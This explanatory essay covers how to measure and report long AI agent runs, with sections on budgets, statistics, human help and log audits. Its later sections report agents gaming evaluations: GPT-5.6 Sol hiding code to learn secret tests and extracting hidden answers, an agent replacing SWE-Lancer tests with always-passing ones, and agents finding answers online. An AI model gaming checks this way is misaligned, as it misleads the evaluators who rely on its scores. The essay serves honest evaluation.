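Mathematics offers an unusually clear comparison between a fixed budget and repeated attempts with looser limits. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and a tool that showed how much money and time remained.

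A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varying harness settings. It solved 5 across all attempts.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
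| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The score of two does not look like luck, because Astra solved the first two conjectures every time, always for less than $300. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so those successes required the larger budget. Repeated attempts also mattered, since Astra solved two of those three only once in three tries. The researchers spent over $220,000 on all the attempts.

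"Astra solved two" and "Astra solved five" are both true, but only the first is a score that another model can match or beat under the same conditions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, makes this distinction explicitly and keeps Astra's score at 3 per cent. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), also keeps outside solutions separate. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those solutions are weak evidence of what a model can do in one attempt for $300.

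Even a fixed budget can be exceeded if the harness uses the wrong prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the test began, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and did not count a solution to conjecture no. 1 that had cost $405.

This correction can't recreate the intended test exactly. When Astra had really spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 remaining, and the model may have planned its work around that false figure. A tester who sets a money limit should therefore also set a token limit, which stays the same when a company changes its prices.

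### How much a few runs can show

An agent that finishes a game in its only attempt has an observed success rate of 100 per cent, but an agent that usually fails could also succeed once by luck. An *exact 95 per cent interval* gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, assuming that the runs are independent and each has the same chance of success.

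When all *n* runs succeed, the upper end of the interval is 100 per cent. The lower end, *L*, is the success rate at which *n* successes in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

*L*^*n* = 0.025, so *L* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For three runs, the calculation uses the cube root of 0.025, which is about 0.29. The other 2.5 per cent of the usual 5 per cent error is assigned to the other end of the interval. A mix of successes and failures needs a longer calculation, which most statistical software can do.

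| Runs that finished | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

One completed run shows that an agent can finish the task, but gives almost no information about how often it will. Even an agent that completes ten runs out of ten could have a true failure rate of 30%. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw called for ten full playthroughs. That is a sensible minimum, but ten runs per model would still miss small differences between models.

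Comparing agents takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose agent A succeeds in all three of its runs and agent B fails in all three. If the agents were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a split this extreme, in either direction, 10 per cent of the time. Three runs per agent therefore cannot meet the usual 5 per cent standard, even with the most one-sided result possible. With four runs each, the chance of a complete split falls to about 3 per cent.

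The runs must also be independent. If the tester starts three runs from the same save, with the same random numbers and the model set to always give its most likely answer, the runs may be nearly identical. Changing the prompt after two failed runs is a separate problem, because the third run then tests a different agent.

It is also important to test an agent on several tasks, because ten runs of Pokémon Red can show how reliably it finishes that game but not how it would do in another. In Tang and colleagues' real-time test, no model completed more than 44 per cent of the tasks on average, but GPT-6 Astra completed 36 per cent of them in all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, it would have completed fewer than 9 per cent of them three times in a row, so some tasks were evidently easy for it and others nearly impossible.

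Completion is also a poor score when there are few runs, because it reduces weeks of play to a yes or no. A score of "0 of 5" doesn't show that the five failed runs ended at two, two, three, six and six badges. With so few runs, the tester should list every result, since an average of 3.8 badges would hide the gap between the runs that stopped early and those that got much further.

### Runs cut off by a newer model

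Long runs often end because a better model comes out, as Opus 4.5's run did in Victory Road. Such a run is not a success, but calling it a failure assumes that the old model would never have finished.

The published step limit often determines the result. Opus 4.5 had used about 230,000 steps, so it would have failed a test with a limit of 100,000. If a new model had replaced it after 40,000 steps, nobody could know whether the old one would have finished within the limit.

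Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The tester knows that the agent had not finished by a certain step, but not what would have happened later. The tester can still use the run by counting it among the runs in progress until the step at which it ended. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, is based on this idea.

Here is an invented example with five runs and a limit of 60,000 steps:

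1. One run finishes after 20,000 steps. Four of the five are still unfinished, or 80 per cent.
2. Another finishes after 30,000. One of the four remaining runs has finished, so the unfinished share falls to 80 × 3/4 = 60 per cent.
3. The operator cuts off a run at 35,000 because a new model has arrived. The unfinished share stays at 60 per cent, but only two runs remain.
4. One of these finishes after 50,000, so the share falls to 60 × 1/2 = 30 per cent.
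5. The last run reaches the limit without finishing.

The estimated chance of finishing within 60,000 steps is therefore 70 per cent. Counting the cut-off run as a failure would give 60 per cent, and leaving it out would give 75. With only five runs, all three estimates are very uncertain, so the tester should also report that three runs finished, one reached the limit and one was cut off at 35,000 steps.

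The method works only if the reason for ending a run is unrelated to how the run was going. Ending a run because of a new release usually meets this condition. But if the operator lets promising runs continue and stops the hopeless ones, the estimate will be too high. For example, Hershey probably abandoned the Claude 3.7 stream partly because it was making little progress, so treating that run as if it had ended for an unrelated reason would overstate the model's performance. The operator can prevent this bias by deciding in advance that a new release ends every run or none of them.

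### Testing with little money

A tester who cannot afford ten full games can still learn from shorter runs. The PokéAgent organisers ended their route at the first badge so that teams could improve their agents at a reasonable cost. Many harnesses need compaction even for this shorter route.

Several runs to an early milestone are usually a better use of a budget than one run that gets a little further. Hu's Claude Fable 5 agent won its first badge in Pokémon FireRed for $65.40. At that price, $400 would pay for six attempts, and six successes would put the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate at 54 per cent. The tester would learn how reliably the agent handles the opening, but nothing about the boulder puzzles or the final battles. The opening is also the part of a famous game that a model is most likely to know from training.

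Starting from saved positions lets the tester reach the difficult parts without playing through the hours before them. For example, ten attempts at the boulders in Victory Road could all start from the same save just outside it. But the tester then chooses the agent's team and supplies, while an agent that played from the beginning might have arrived with weaker creatures and no money.

The agent's notes are a harder problem. If they are empty, the agent lacks information it would normally have collected by that point. If the tester writes them, they count as human help. Copying them from an earlier agent's run avoids both problems, but the test then depends on how well that agent took notes.

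Short segments from different parts of the game cover more kinds of difficulty, and the tester can choose them before the first run to avoid picking segments that suit a favourite model. However, multiplying their success rates does not give the chance of finishing the whole game. Five segments with a 90 per cent success rate each multiply to 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. The success rate for full runs could be lower, because an agent may carry a false note or a weak team from one part into the next, or higher, because it may have learned something useful earlier.

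If there is money left for one long run, it is best used to look for problems that short runs cannot reveal, such as an error in the notes that does no harm until 10,000 steps later. A single run won't show how often that happens, but the tester can then save the game just before the error matters and rerun that part several times.

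## Measuring how much help was worth

People helped in many of the best-known long runs. Under the model rule, everything the agent does after a hint counts as assisted, but that label doesn't show how far the agent would have got alone. The number of interventions doesn't show this either, because one hint may save an agent ten minutes while another may keep the whole run from failing.

### What one rescue can add

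Suppose a game has 15 milestones and an agent has a 5 per cent chance of getting permanently stuck at each. Alone, it finishes 0.95^15, or 46 per cent, of its runs. If a person may free it once per run, it also finishes the runs in which it would have got stuck exactly once:

P(finish) = 0.95^15 + 15 × 0.05 × 0.95^14 ≈ 0.46 + 0.37 = 0.83

The model is the same in both cases, but the agent now finishes about five runs in six. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

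- the risk is the same at every milestone, and the milestones are independent;
- the person can tell a permanent failure from a temporary one;
- the rescue does not change how the agent plays afterwards;
- the rescue always works.

The last assumption matters most. If rescues work only half the time, the second term shrinks to 0.18 and the agent finishes 65 per cent of its runs. If rescues never work, help adds nothing, although the log still records the interventions.

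The first assumption matters too. Suppose that one obstacle stops the agent 54 per cent of the time and the other 14 never do. Without help, this agent also finishes 46 per cent of its runs, but with one reliable rescue it finishes all of them. Two agents that finish equally often without help can therefore gain very different amounts from the same help.

The timing of help also matters. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of stalling at each milestone, and half of those stalls are permanent. Its chance of finishing alone is still 46 per cent. A patient helper saves the one rescue for a permanent stall, while an impatient one uses it at the first stall, permanent or not.

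| Helper | Runs with an intervention | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46% |
| Patient | 54% | 83% |
| Impatient | 79% | 72% |

The impatient helper intervenes in more runs but adds 26 percentage points, compared with 37 for the patient one. Ranking the two by number of interventions would therefore put them in the wrong order.

#### A rescue can fail

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PokeGym* whether simple rescues work. They used the first version of the benchmark, which later grew to 114 tasks. It had 30 tasks in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a 3D game in which the agent sees only the picture. Whenever GPT-5.2 made three moves in a row without changing position, the software either sent it a message saying it was stuck or took over the controls for a few actions, which counted against the agent's step limit.

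| Response to a stuck agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.7% |
| A message that it was stuck | 43.3% |
| Three steps backwards | 62.2% |
| Two steps backwards and a turn | 50.0% |

The best rescue added less than four points, which could easily be luck, and the other two lowered the score. The message may have failed because it contained nothing new. In a separate analysis of failed attempts, GPT-5.2 had recognised that it was stuck but couldn't get free in about 46 per cent of its failures, and hadn't noticed it was stuck in only 11 per cent. GPT-5.2 categorised the failures itself, and its labels agreed only moderately well with human reviewers' labels.

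These rescues were crude, and a person watching the screen would probably do better than a rule that always walks backwards. Still, the test is a good reason not to assume that help works.

### Counting interventions and the work between them

The easiest method is to count the interventions and measure how much work the agent does between them. If a run of 30,000 steps has two interventions, the agent worked alone for an average of 10,000 steps at a time. This average helps in planning how much attention an agent needs. Using it to measure what the help was worth assumes that the interventions are of similar size and that the person steps in only when necessary.

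Both assumptions often fail. A single message may contain ten corrections, and an operator who saves up corrections for one long message can halve the message count while giving just as much help. A better log records the exact words of each message, what the agent was doing at the time, and how many steps had passed since it last made progress.

Measurements of how long an agent works can also count different things. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic reports that only one in a thousand turns by Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted longer than about 42 minutes. At the time, METR's 50% time horizon for a leading model was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures, because METR counts human working time in tests without interruptions, while the 42 minutes are the model's own running time in ordinary use, where it stops to ask questions and people interrupt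 it.

OpenAI reports that in its own research, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant human steering.

That is plausible, but "involved" is weaker than "needed". OpenAI doesn't describe the interventions, which could range from supplying a missing password to providing a completely new plan. Some of the agents might have finished without them.

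Suppose agents complete 40 per cent of tasks of this length, and half of those successes involve an intervention. They then complete 20 per cent of all the tasks without help. Counting interventions can only place the success rate they would have had without help between 20 per cent, if every intervention was essential, and 40 per cent, if none was. This assumes that interventions never turned a success into a failure.

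### Grading the run on a scale

A grade describes the division of labour between the person and the AI in a single word or number. This works only if the division stayed roughly the same throughout the work, or if a rater can average it sensibly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents in general, based on the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The operator directs the work, and the observer only watches it.

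*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a coarser scale for mathematics, which classifies work as mainly human, collaborative, or essentially autonomous. A separate scale rates how significant the result is.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, applies a scale from Epoch AI to the company's own research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

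In August, 26 per cent of the measured work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none was at AL5. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so over 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still directed the work closely. It is therefore fair to say both that Claude leads a quarter of the research and that people closely direct most of it.

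Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The records may also be incomplete, since a request to an agent leaves a message but an engineer who finds and fixes a mistake in its output may leave no trace in Slack. Asking the engineers to rate a sample of their own projects would show whether the models tend to overlook such work.

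The scales would grade some of the Pokémon runs differently. In Gemini's second run through Pokémon Blue, Joel Zhang set the goal, built the harness and then mostly watched, which made him close to an observer on the scale for agents in general. The grade is less clear on Epoch AI's scale, because AL5 requires the AI to find the problem and decide what work to do, and Zhang had done both before the run began.

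A grade for a whole run can also hide a brief but decisive piece of help. An operator who gives one hint in 100,000 steps is an observer for nearly the whole run, but the agent might never have finished without that hint. An agent that makes no progress for a month without human help also earns a very high autonomy grade. Only the mathematical proposal addresses this second problem, because it rates the result separately.

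### Giving help in fixed doses

A more direct way to measure help is to give different amounts of it and compare the scores. The tester writes every version of the help in advance, so no operator decides during the run what the agent needs.

PokeGym measured how much help was worth with ten quests, each at three levels of guidance. At the lowest level, the agent received only the goal, for example to find a hotel owner and talk to him. Step guidance added the stages, such as entering the house by the door. Visual guidance also described what to look for, in this case the owner behind the reception desk.

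Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Each model attempted every quest five times at each level, making 50 attempts per level. The table lists average success rates in per cent and the gaps between levels in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Goal only | Step guidance | Visual guidance | Gain from steps | Further gain from visual details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 59.4 | −3.3 | +2.8 |
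| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.2 | 74.4 | 44.4 | +17.2 | −30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 50.6 | 48.9 | 56.7 | −1.7 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.1 | 37.2 | 60.0 | −8.9 | +22.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.1 | 46.1 | 50.6 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 41.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 60.6 | +17.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.9 | 43.3 | 49.4 | +4.4 | +6.1 |

The value of help varied by model. A list of stages raised Gemini's score by about 17 points and Claude's by about 18, but did not raise GPT-5.2's. The ranking also changed with the level of help. GPT-5.2 came first when given only the goal, Gemini with step guidance, and Claude with visual guidance.

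Claude's gain came mostly from the mixed quests, which combined several kinds of play. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at these quests with a list of stages and 7 per cent without one. This suggests that Claude mainly needed help dividing a long quest into stages.

Gemini's 30-point loss is harder to explain, since visual guidance contains everything in step guidance and more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the details distracted the model from its own reasoning. Most of the drop was in navigation, where its success rate fell from 70 to 20 per cent. A few misleading phrases could also have caused the loss, because the same wording would affect all five attempts at a quest. Fifty attempts at only ten quests are much weaker evidence than attempts at 50 different quests would be.

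The method assumes that each level of help is at least as useful as the one below it. These results show that this assumption can be false, so a tester should not treat the score with the most help as an upper limit on what the agent can do.

Fixed amounts of help also leave out much of what makes live help valuable. PokeGym gave its guidance before the first step, whereas a person watching a run can wait until the agent fails and then supply the one fact it lacks. A tester can get closer to this by preparing three hints for each likely obstacle, from vague to explicit, and having software release the next one after a fixed number of steps without progress. The score could then be the least explicit hint that gets the agent past the obstacle. The tester still has to guess the obstacles in advance, and the agent may get stuck somewhere else.

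### Restarting from the moment before the help

When a person has already helped, the tester can go back to the moment just before and let the agent continue alone. This is the most direct way to find out what a particular intervention was worth. The procedure is:

1. Before anyone intervenes, the harness saves the game, the notes, the full history and any reasoning it passes from one step to the next.
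2. The person helps, and the run continues.
3. Later, the tester restarts the agent several times from the save without the help, with a fixed step limit.
4. The tester also restarts it several times with the help, because the original success may have been lucky.

Suppose the agent gets past the obstacle in 4 of 10 restarts without help and in 9 of 10 with the hint. The hint raised its success rate at that obstacle by about 50 percentage points. If the agent then has a 60 per cent chance of completing the rest of the game, the hint raised its chance of finishing by about 30 points.

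Ten restarts with the hint and ten without give only a rough answer. If the agent fails all ten without the hint, its true chance of success could still be as high as 31 per cent. If each restart may take 5,000 steps, the 20 restarts could use 100,000 steps, nearly three times as many as Gemini's second run through Pokémon Blue. In a long run with dozens of interventions, the tester would have to choose a few at random to test.

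The method assumes that the restarted agent is in the same position as the original one. But if the restart loses the agent's history, that loss can itself help the agent, as it can after a crash. The save may also come too late to show whether the agent could have avoided a mistake. For example, an agent that threw away an essential item an hour before the hint will fail every time it is restarted without help.

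If an agent gets help several times in one run, restarting before the third hint measures only what that hint was worth to an agent that had already received two others. To measure all the help together, the tester has to restart before the first hint and withhold all of the help.

Outside games, a restart is often impossible because the agent has already sent emails and colleagues have replied. An easier alternative is to compare decisions. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a comparison, in which a model proposed the next step at points in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures suggest that some human direction had become replaceable, but they concern single steps, and a model that usually picks the better next step could still lead a project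 into a dead end with one bad choice.

### A software project under one engineer

In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, directed the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it, but the agents took 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

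Sumner contributed a lot before the main run. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust, and this discussion produced a written guide for the other agents. He had agents work out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, then read the results himself. He also tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work. They shared one copy of the code, and some used commands that hid or discarded changes other agents had not yet saved. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. He later split the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

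For most of the 11 days, he read the output looking for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. Two other Claude agents reviewed each change. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first full version in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors.

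The result works outside Sumner's own tests. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed Claude Code program, evidence that Anthropic had already put the new Bun into everyday use.

Counting Sumner's messages would badly understate his influence, because one change to the instructions could affect 64 agents and hundreds of files. On the general scale for agents, he was an operator while preparing the guide and closer to an approver while the agents wrote code. The agents also had two kinds of help that no log of the 11 days would include. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, with about a million checks, did not depend on the program's language.

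Nobody knows how the project would have gone with an engineer who had not written the original, or with no one watching after the first day. But a software project is fairly easy to restart from an earlier point because developers keep old versions of the code. Someone could restart this one from its second minute, leave the original instructions in place and see whether the agents resolve the conflict themselves. That test would take little effort, but it would measure the effect of only one of Sumner's many decisions.

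### Two research papers that failed with help

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two research papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was how to control the personality traits of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

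Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with $3,000 for model fees and separate credit for computing. The original authors wrote the questions without suggesting a promising approach and helped set the budgets. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told these agents to spend longer exploring.

During the runs, people stepped in three times:

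- they repaired a fault in OpenClaw that affected Anthropic's models;
- they extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated below the standard for acceptance;
- they asked for clearer rewrites, because the first versions were almost unreadable.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had surveyed 11 colleagues in advance, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

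The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. Neither agent had spent half of its budget for model fees. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, had nearly all the same problems.

Because the papers failed even with help, the exact value of the interventions matters less here than if they had succeeded. The extra day let the personality agent try one more method in a nine-hour experiment, but that method also failed. The repair may have mattered more, since the agents might have produced no papers at all without it.

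Both runs also had help from AI reviewers that didn't work. The reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later criticised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, GPT-5.2 in PokeGym did not find a way out even after the software told it that it was stuck.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions using their own approaches. The results are still good evidence that these agents lacked research judgement more than they lacked engineering skill. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can judge the results.

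Nobody gave the agents any judgement while they worked, so it is still unknown how much they lacked. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious idea within the first ten hours, after small, weak experiments. A tester could restart each agent from that point, have one of the original authors tell it to test the idea again on a larger dataset, and then leave it alone. If that produced an acceptable paper, one sentence from an expert would have helped more than the extra day and the rewrite combined.

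## Checking and reporting a run

Testers can restart an agent from the moment before a hint only if someone kept a full record of the run. A final score omits most of that record. *Transect* (2026), a paper on observing long agent runs, lists abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test among the omissions. A detailed record also lets testers learn more from each run, which matters because few can repeat a run many times.

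### What a complete log holds

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into the agent's inputs, the steps it took, and its final result with the grading. For a long game, a complete log holds:

- **the starting conditions:** the exact model and its settings, every prompt in full, the tool descriptions, the harness code with a version number, and the starting save;
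- **each step:** the time, the screenshot and text that the harness sent, the model's whole reply, the tool call, any error message, and the moment at which each button press reached the game;
- **the memory:** every version of the notes and every summary;
- **human actions:** every message, repair, restart and setting that a person changed, with the time and the reason;
- **the scoring:** the data that the scoring program used to decide that the agent had reached a milestone.

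The harness should save the exact input the agent receives at each step. Instructions can come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards what the agent saw. The log should also be stored where the agent can't alter it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a log an agent can alter is weak evidence of what the agent did.

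### How a second person uses the log

The checker should be someone who did not run the test. For a game, the check could go like this:

1. **Confirm that the harness stayed the same.** The operator publishes a hash of the harness before the first step. A hash is a short code calculated from a set of files, and it changes if anybody alters a single character. The checker calculates it again from the files in use at the end.

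2. **Replay the button presses.** The checker loads the starting save and feeds the recorded presses to the emulator at the recorded moments. If the emulator behaves the same way each time, the same badges should appear at the same steps. The replay doesn't need the model, so it costs nothing in model fees.

3. **Account for everything the model received.** A program rebuilds each input from the screenshot, the notes and the fixed prompt, then compares it with the input in the log. Any extra sentence came from somewhere else.

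4. **Look for gaps.** A long pause, a restart or a sudden jump in the team's health should match an entry in the list of human actions.

5. **Search for knowledge the agent should not have had.** The checker looks for facts that appear in the agent's reasoning before they appear on the screen, and for commands that open files or web pages.

Hu's Pokémon harness does part of step 3 during the run by stopping with an error if a message to the model contains anything besides one image and one block of text. Hu also published the harness code, the model's reasoning and all 2,000 frames, so a checker can look for help that the harness would miss. For example, a hint that somebody typed into the agent's notes file would pass, because the notes are part of the text block. To find it, the checker has to compare the notes at each step with the last version the agent wrote.

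A program should check every input, because a person reading a random sample will probably miss a rare hint. If an operator gave one hint in 30,000 steps, a checker who read 300 steps chosen at random would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

For questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent cheated, researchers often have a language model read the log first. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several such tools. In PaperBench, which tests agents on reproducing research papers, a judge program searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks any attempt containing them for review. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing such a judge against human labels on logs not used to write its instructions. For rare and serious events, they prefer false alarms to missed cases, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

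No check of this kind is complete. An operator could invent a log, or leave out a conversation with the agent and edit the later steps to match. Livestreaming the test publicly or running it on a computer that somebody else controls makes that much harder.

### Success by an unintended route

An agent can also reach the goal without doing the work the test was meant to measure. In Pokémon, an agent with a code tool might open the emulator's files and read the location of a hidden item, or write a badge directly into the save file.

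Agents have found such routes in other benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes eight cases in which agents on a web-research benchmark found the answers online, either in the published dataset or in papers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any tasks. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent didn't need the password to replace them with tests that always pass.

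Shortcuts can greatly inflate a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores earned through a shortcut with scores that reflect the intended work. In five such pairs, the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score. The largest gap came from a grading program that gave credit for an empty submission. These cases had a known flaw, so they don't show how much shortcuts inflate scores on a typical benchmark.

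The early Pokémon games contain programming errors that let a player skip much of the story with ordinary button presses. Speedrunners allow such tricks in some categories and ban them in others. An agent that used one would have finished the game, but its result would be little evidence that it can plan across the whole story. The operator should decide before the run how to count such a result.

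#### One model, three scores

METR (2026) had to make this decision in June, when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

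| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. As The Decoder points out, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, so Sol appears either below that model or far above it, depending on the method.

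Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may only have taken an easier route. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the results from the remaining tasks will overstate its ability. In Sol's case, discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

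METR's standard method seems the best choice for a main score, because the model has not shown that it can do the tasks on which it cheated. The tester should still publish the other figures. In a long game, the tester need not count the whole run as a failure, because the milestones reached before the unintended route remain valid, much as progress before a hint does under the model rule on human help.

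METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats. A report that gives the cheating rate but not the prompt is therefore hard to interpret.

### When reading the logs changed the results

Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers and must follow company policy. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the stronger models did unusually badly. Two language models, which were not shown the agent's grade, then read the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, and judged whether the agent deserved credit. The researchers checked each task by hand afterwards.

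Researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

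The average was 20.8 per cent across all the tasks and 40.0 per cent across the half without faults, so the 25 faulty tasks must have averaged only 1.6 per cent. Agents almost never completed those tasks reliably, so removing them would have nearly doubled the score whatever the reason for the failures. The manual check is good evidence that the faults were real. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

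Zhu and colleagues had already found a fault of the second kind in the same benchmark. In some tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-changeable ticket, and the grader checks only that the database is the same afterwards. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

Log checks can also expose a faulty harness. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent from τ-bench's official software. After paying for the runs, they found that the agent's prompt included examples from the benchmark itself, so they discarded the results.

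#### Is it worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections, including that a well-built benchmark would not need log checks. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut. The examples from SWE-Lancer and τ-bench support this reply, since experienced people built both benchmarks.

A test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, so the way it succeeds matters. An agent that succeeded in Pokémon by editing its save file would have no such file to edit in most real jobs. The objection that only results count may hold for a customer who just wants the job done.

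The third and most practical objection is that a language model reading logs can make mistakes too, and the money might be better spent on more runs. That can be a reasonable choice for short tasks, but if a game takes weeks, another run costs far more than having a model read the existing log a few times. Still, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that such a log can contain hundreds of millions of tokens and that one reading may miss something. They recommend publishing logs partly so that other people can check them again.

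### What existing standards ask for

Several groups have proposed rules for testing agents or reporting the results. They differ most in how they treat human help.

| Standard | What it requires | Does it ask about human help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues | Tasks that test the intended skill, reliable grading, open data and software, statistical uncertainty, and comparison with people and with trivial agents | No |
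| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | A shared harness that records costs, every call to the model and full traces, with all logs published | Not among the items it records |
| ARC Prize's verified scores | Hidden tasks and a fixed procedure that ARC Prize runs itself | Indirectly, since it may reject software that needs manual help |
| *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* | Exact model, harness, environment, type of success, repeated trials with costs, and archived traces | Yes, how often people intervened |
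| Open-world recommendations, by Kapoor and colleagues | A stated purpose, trial runs, live monitoring, costs, published logs and a record of interventions | Yes, when, why and how |

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks, and none met all 13 of its reporting criteria. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) fills in the checklist for a new benchmark. It describes a separate agent that inspects every run for cheating, and it acknowledges that the benchmark has no human researchers for comparison. The checklist has no item about hints, so someone could follow it closely and still publish a run full of hints without mentioning them.

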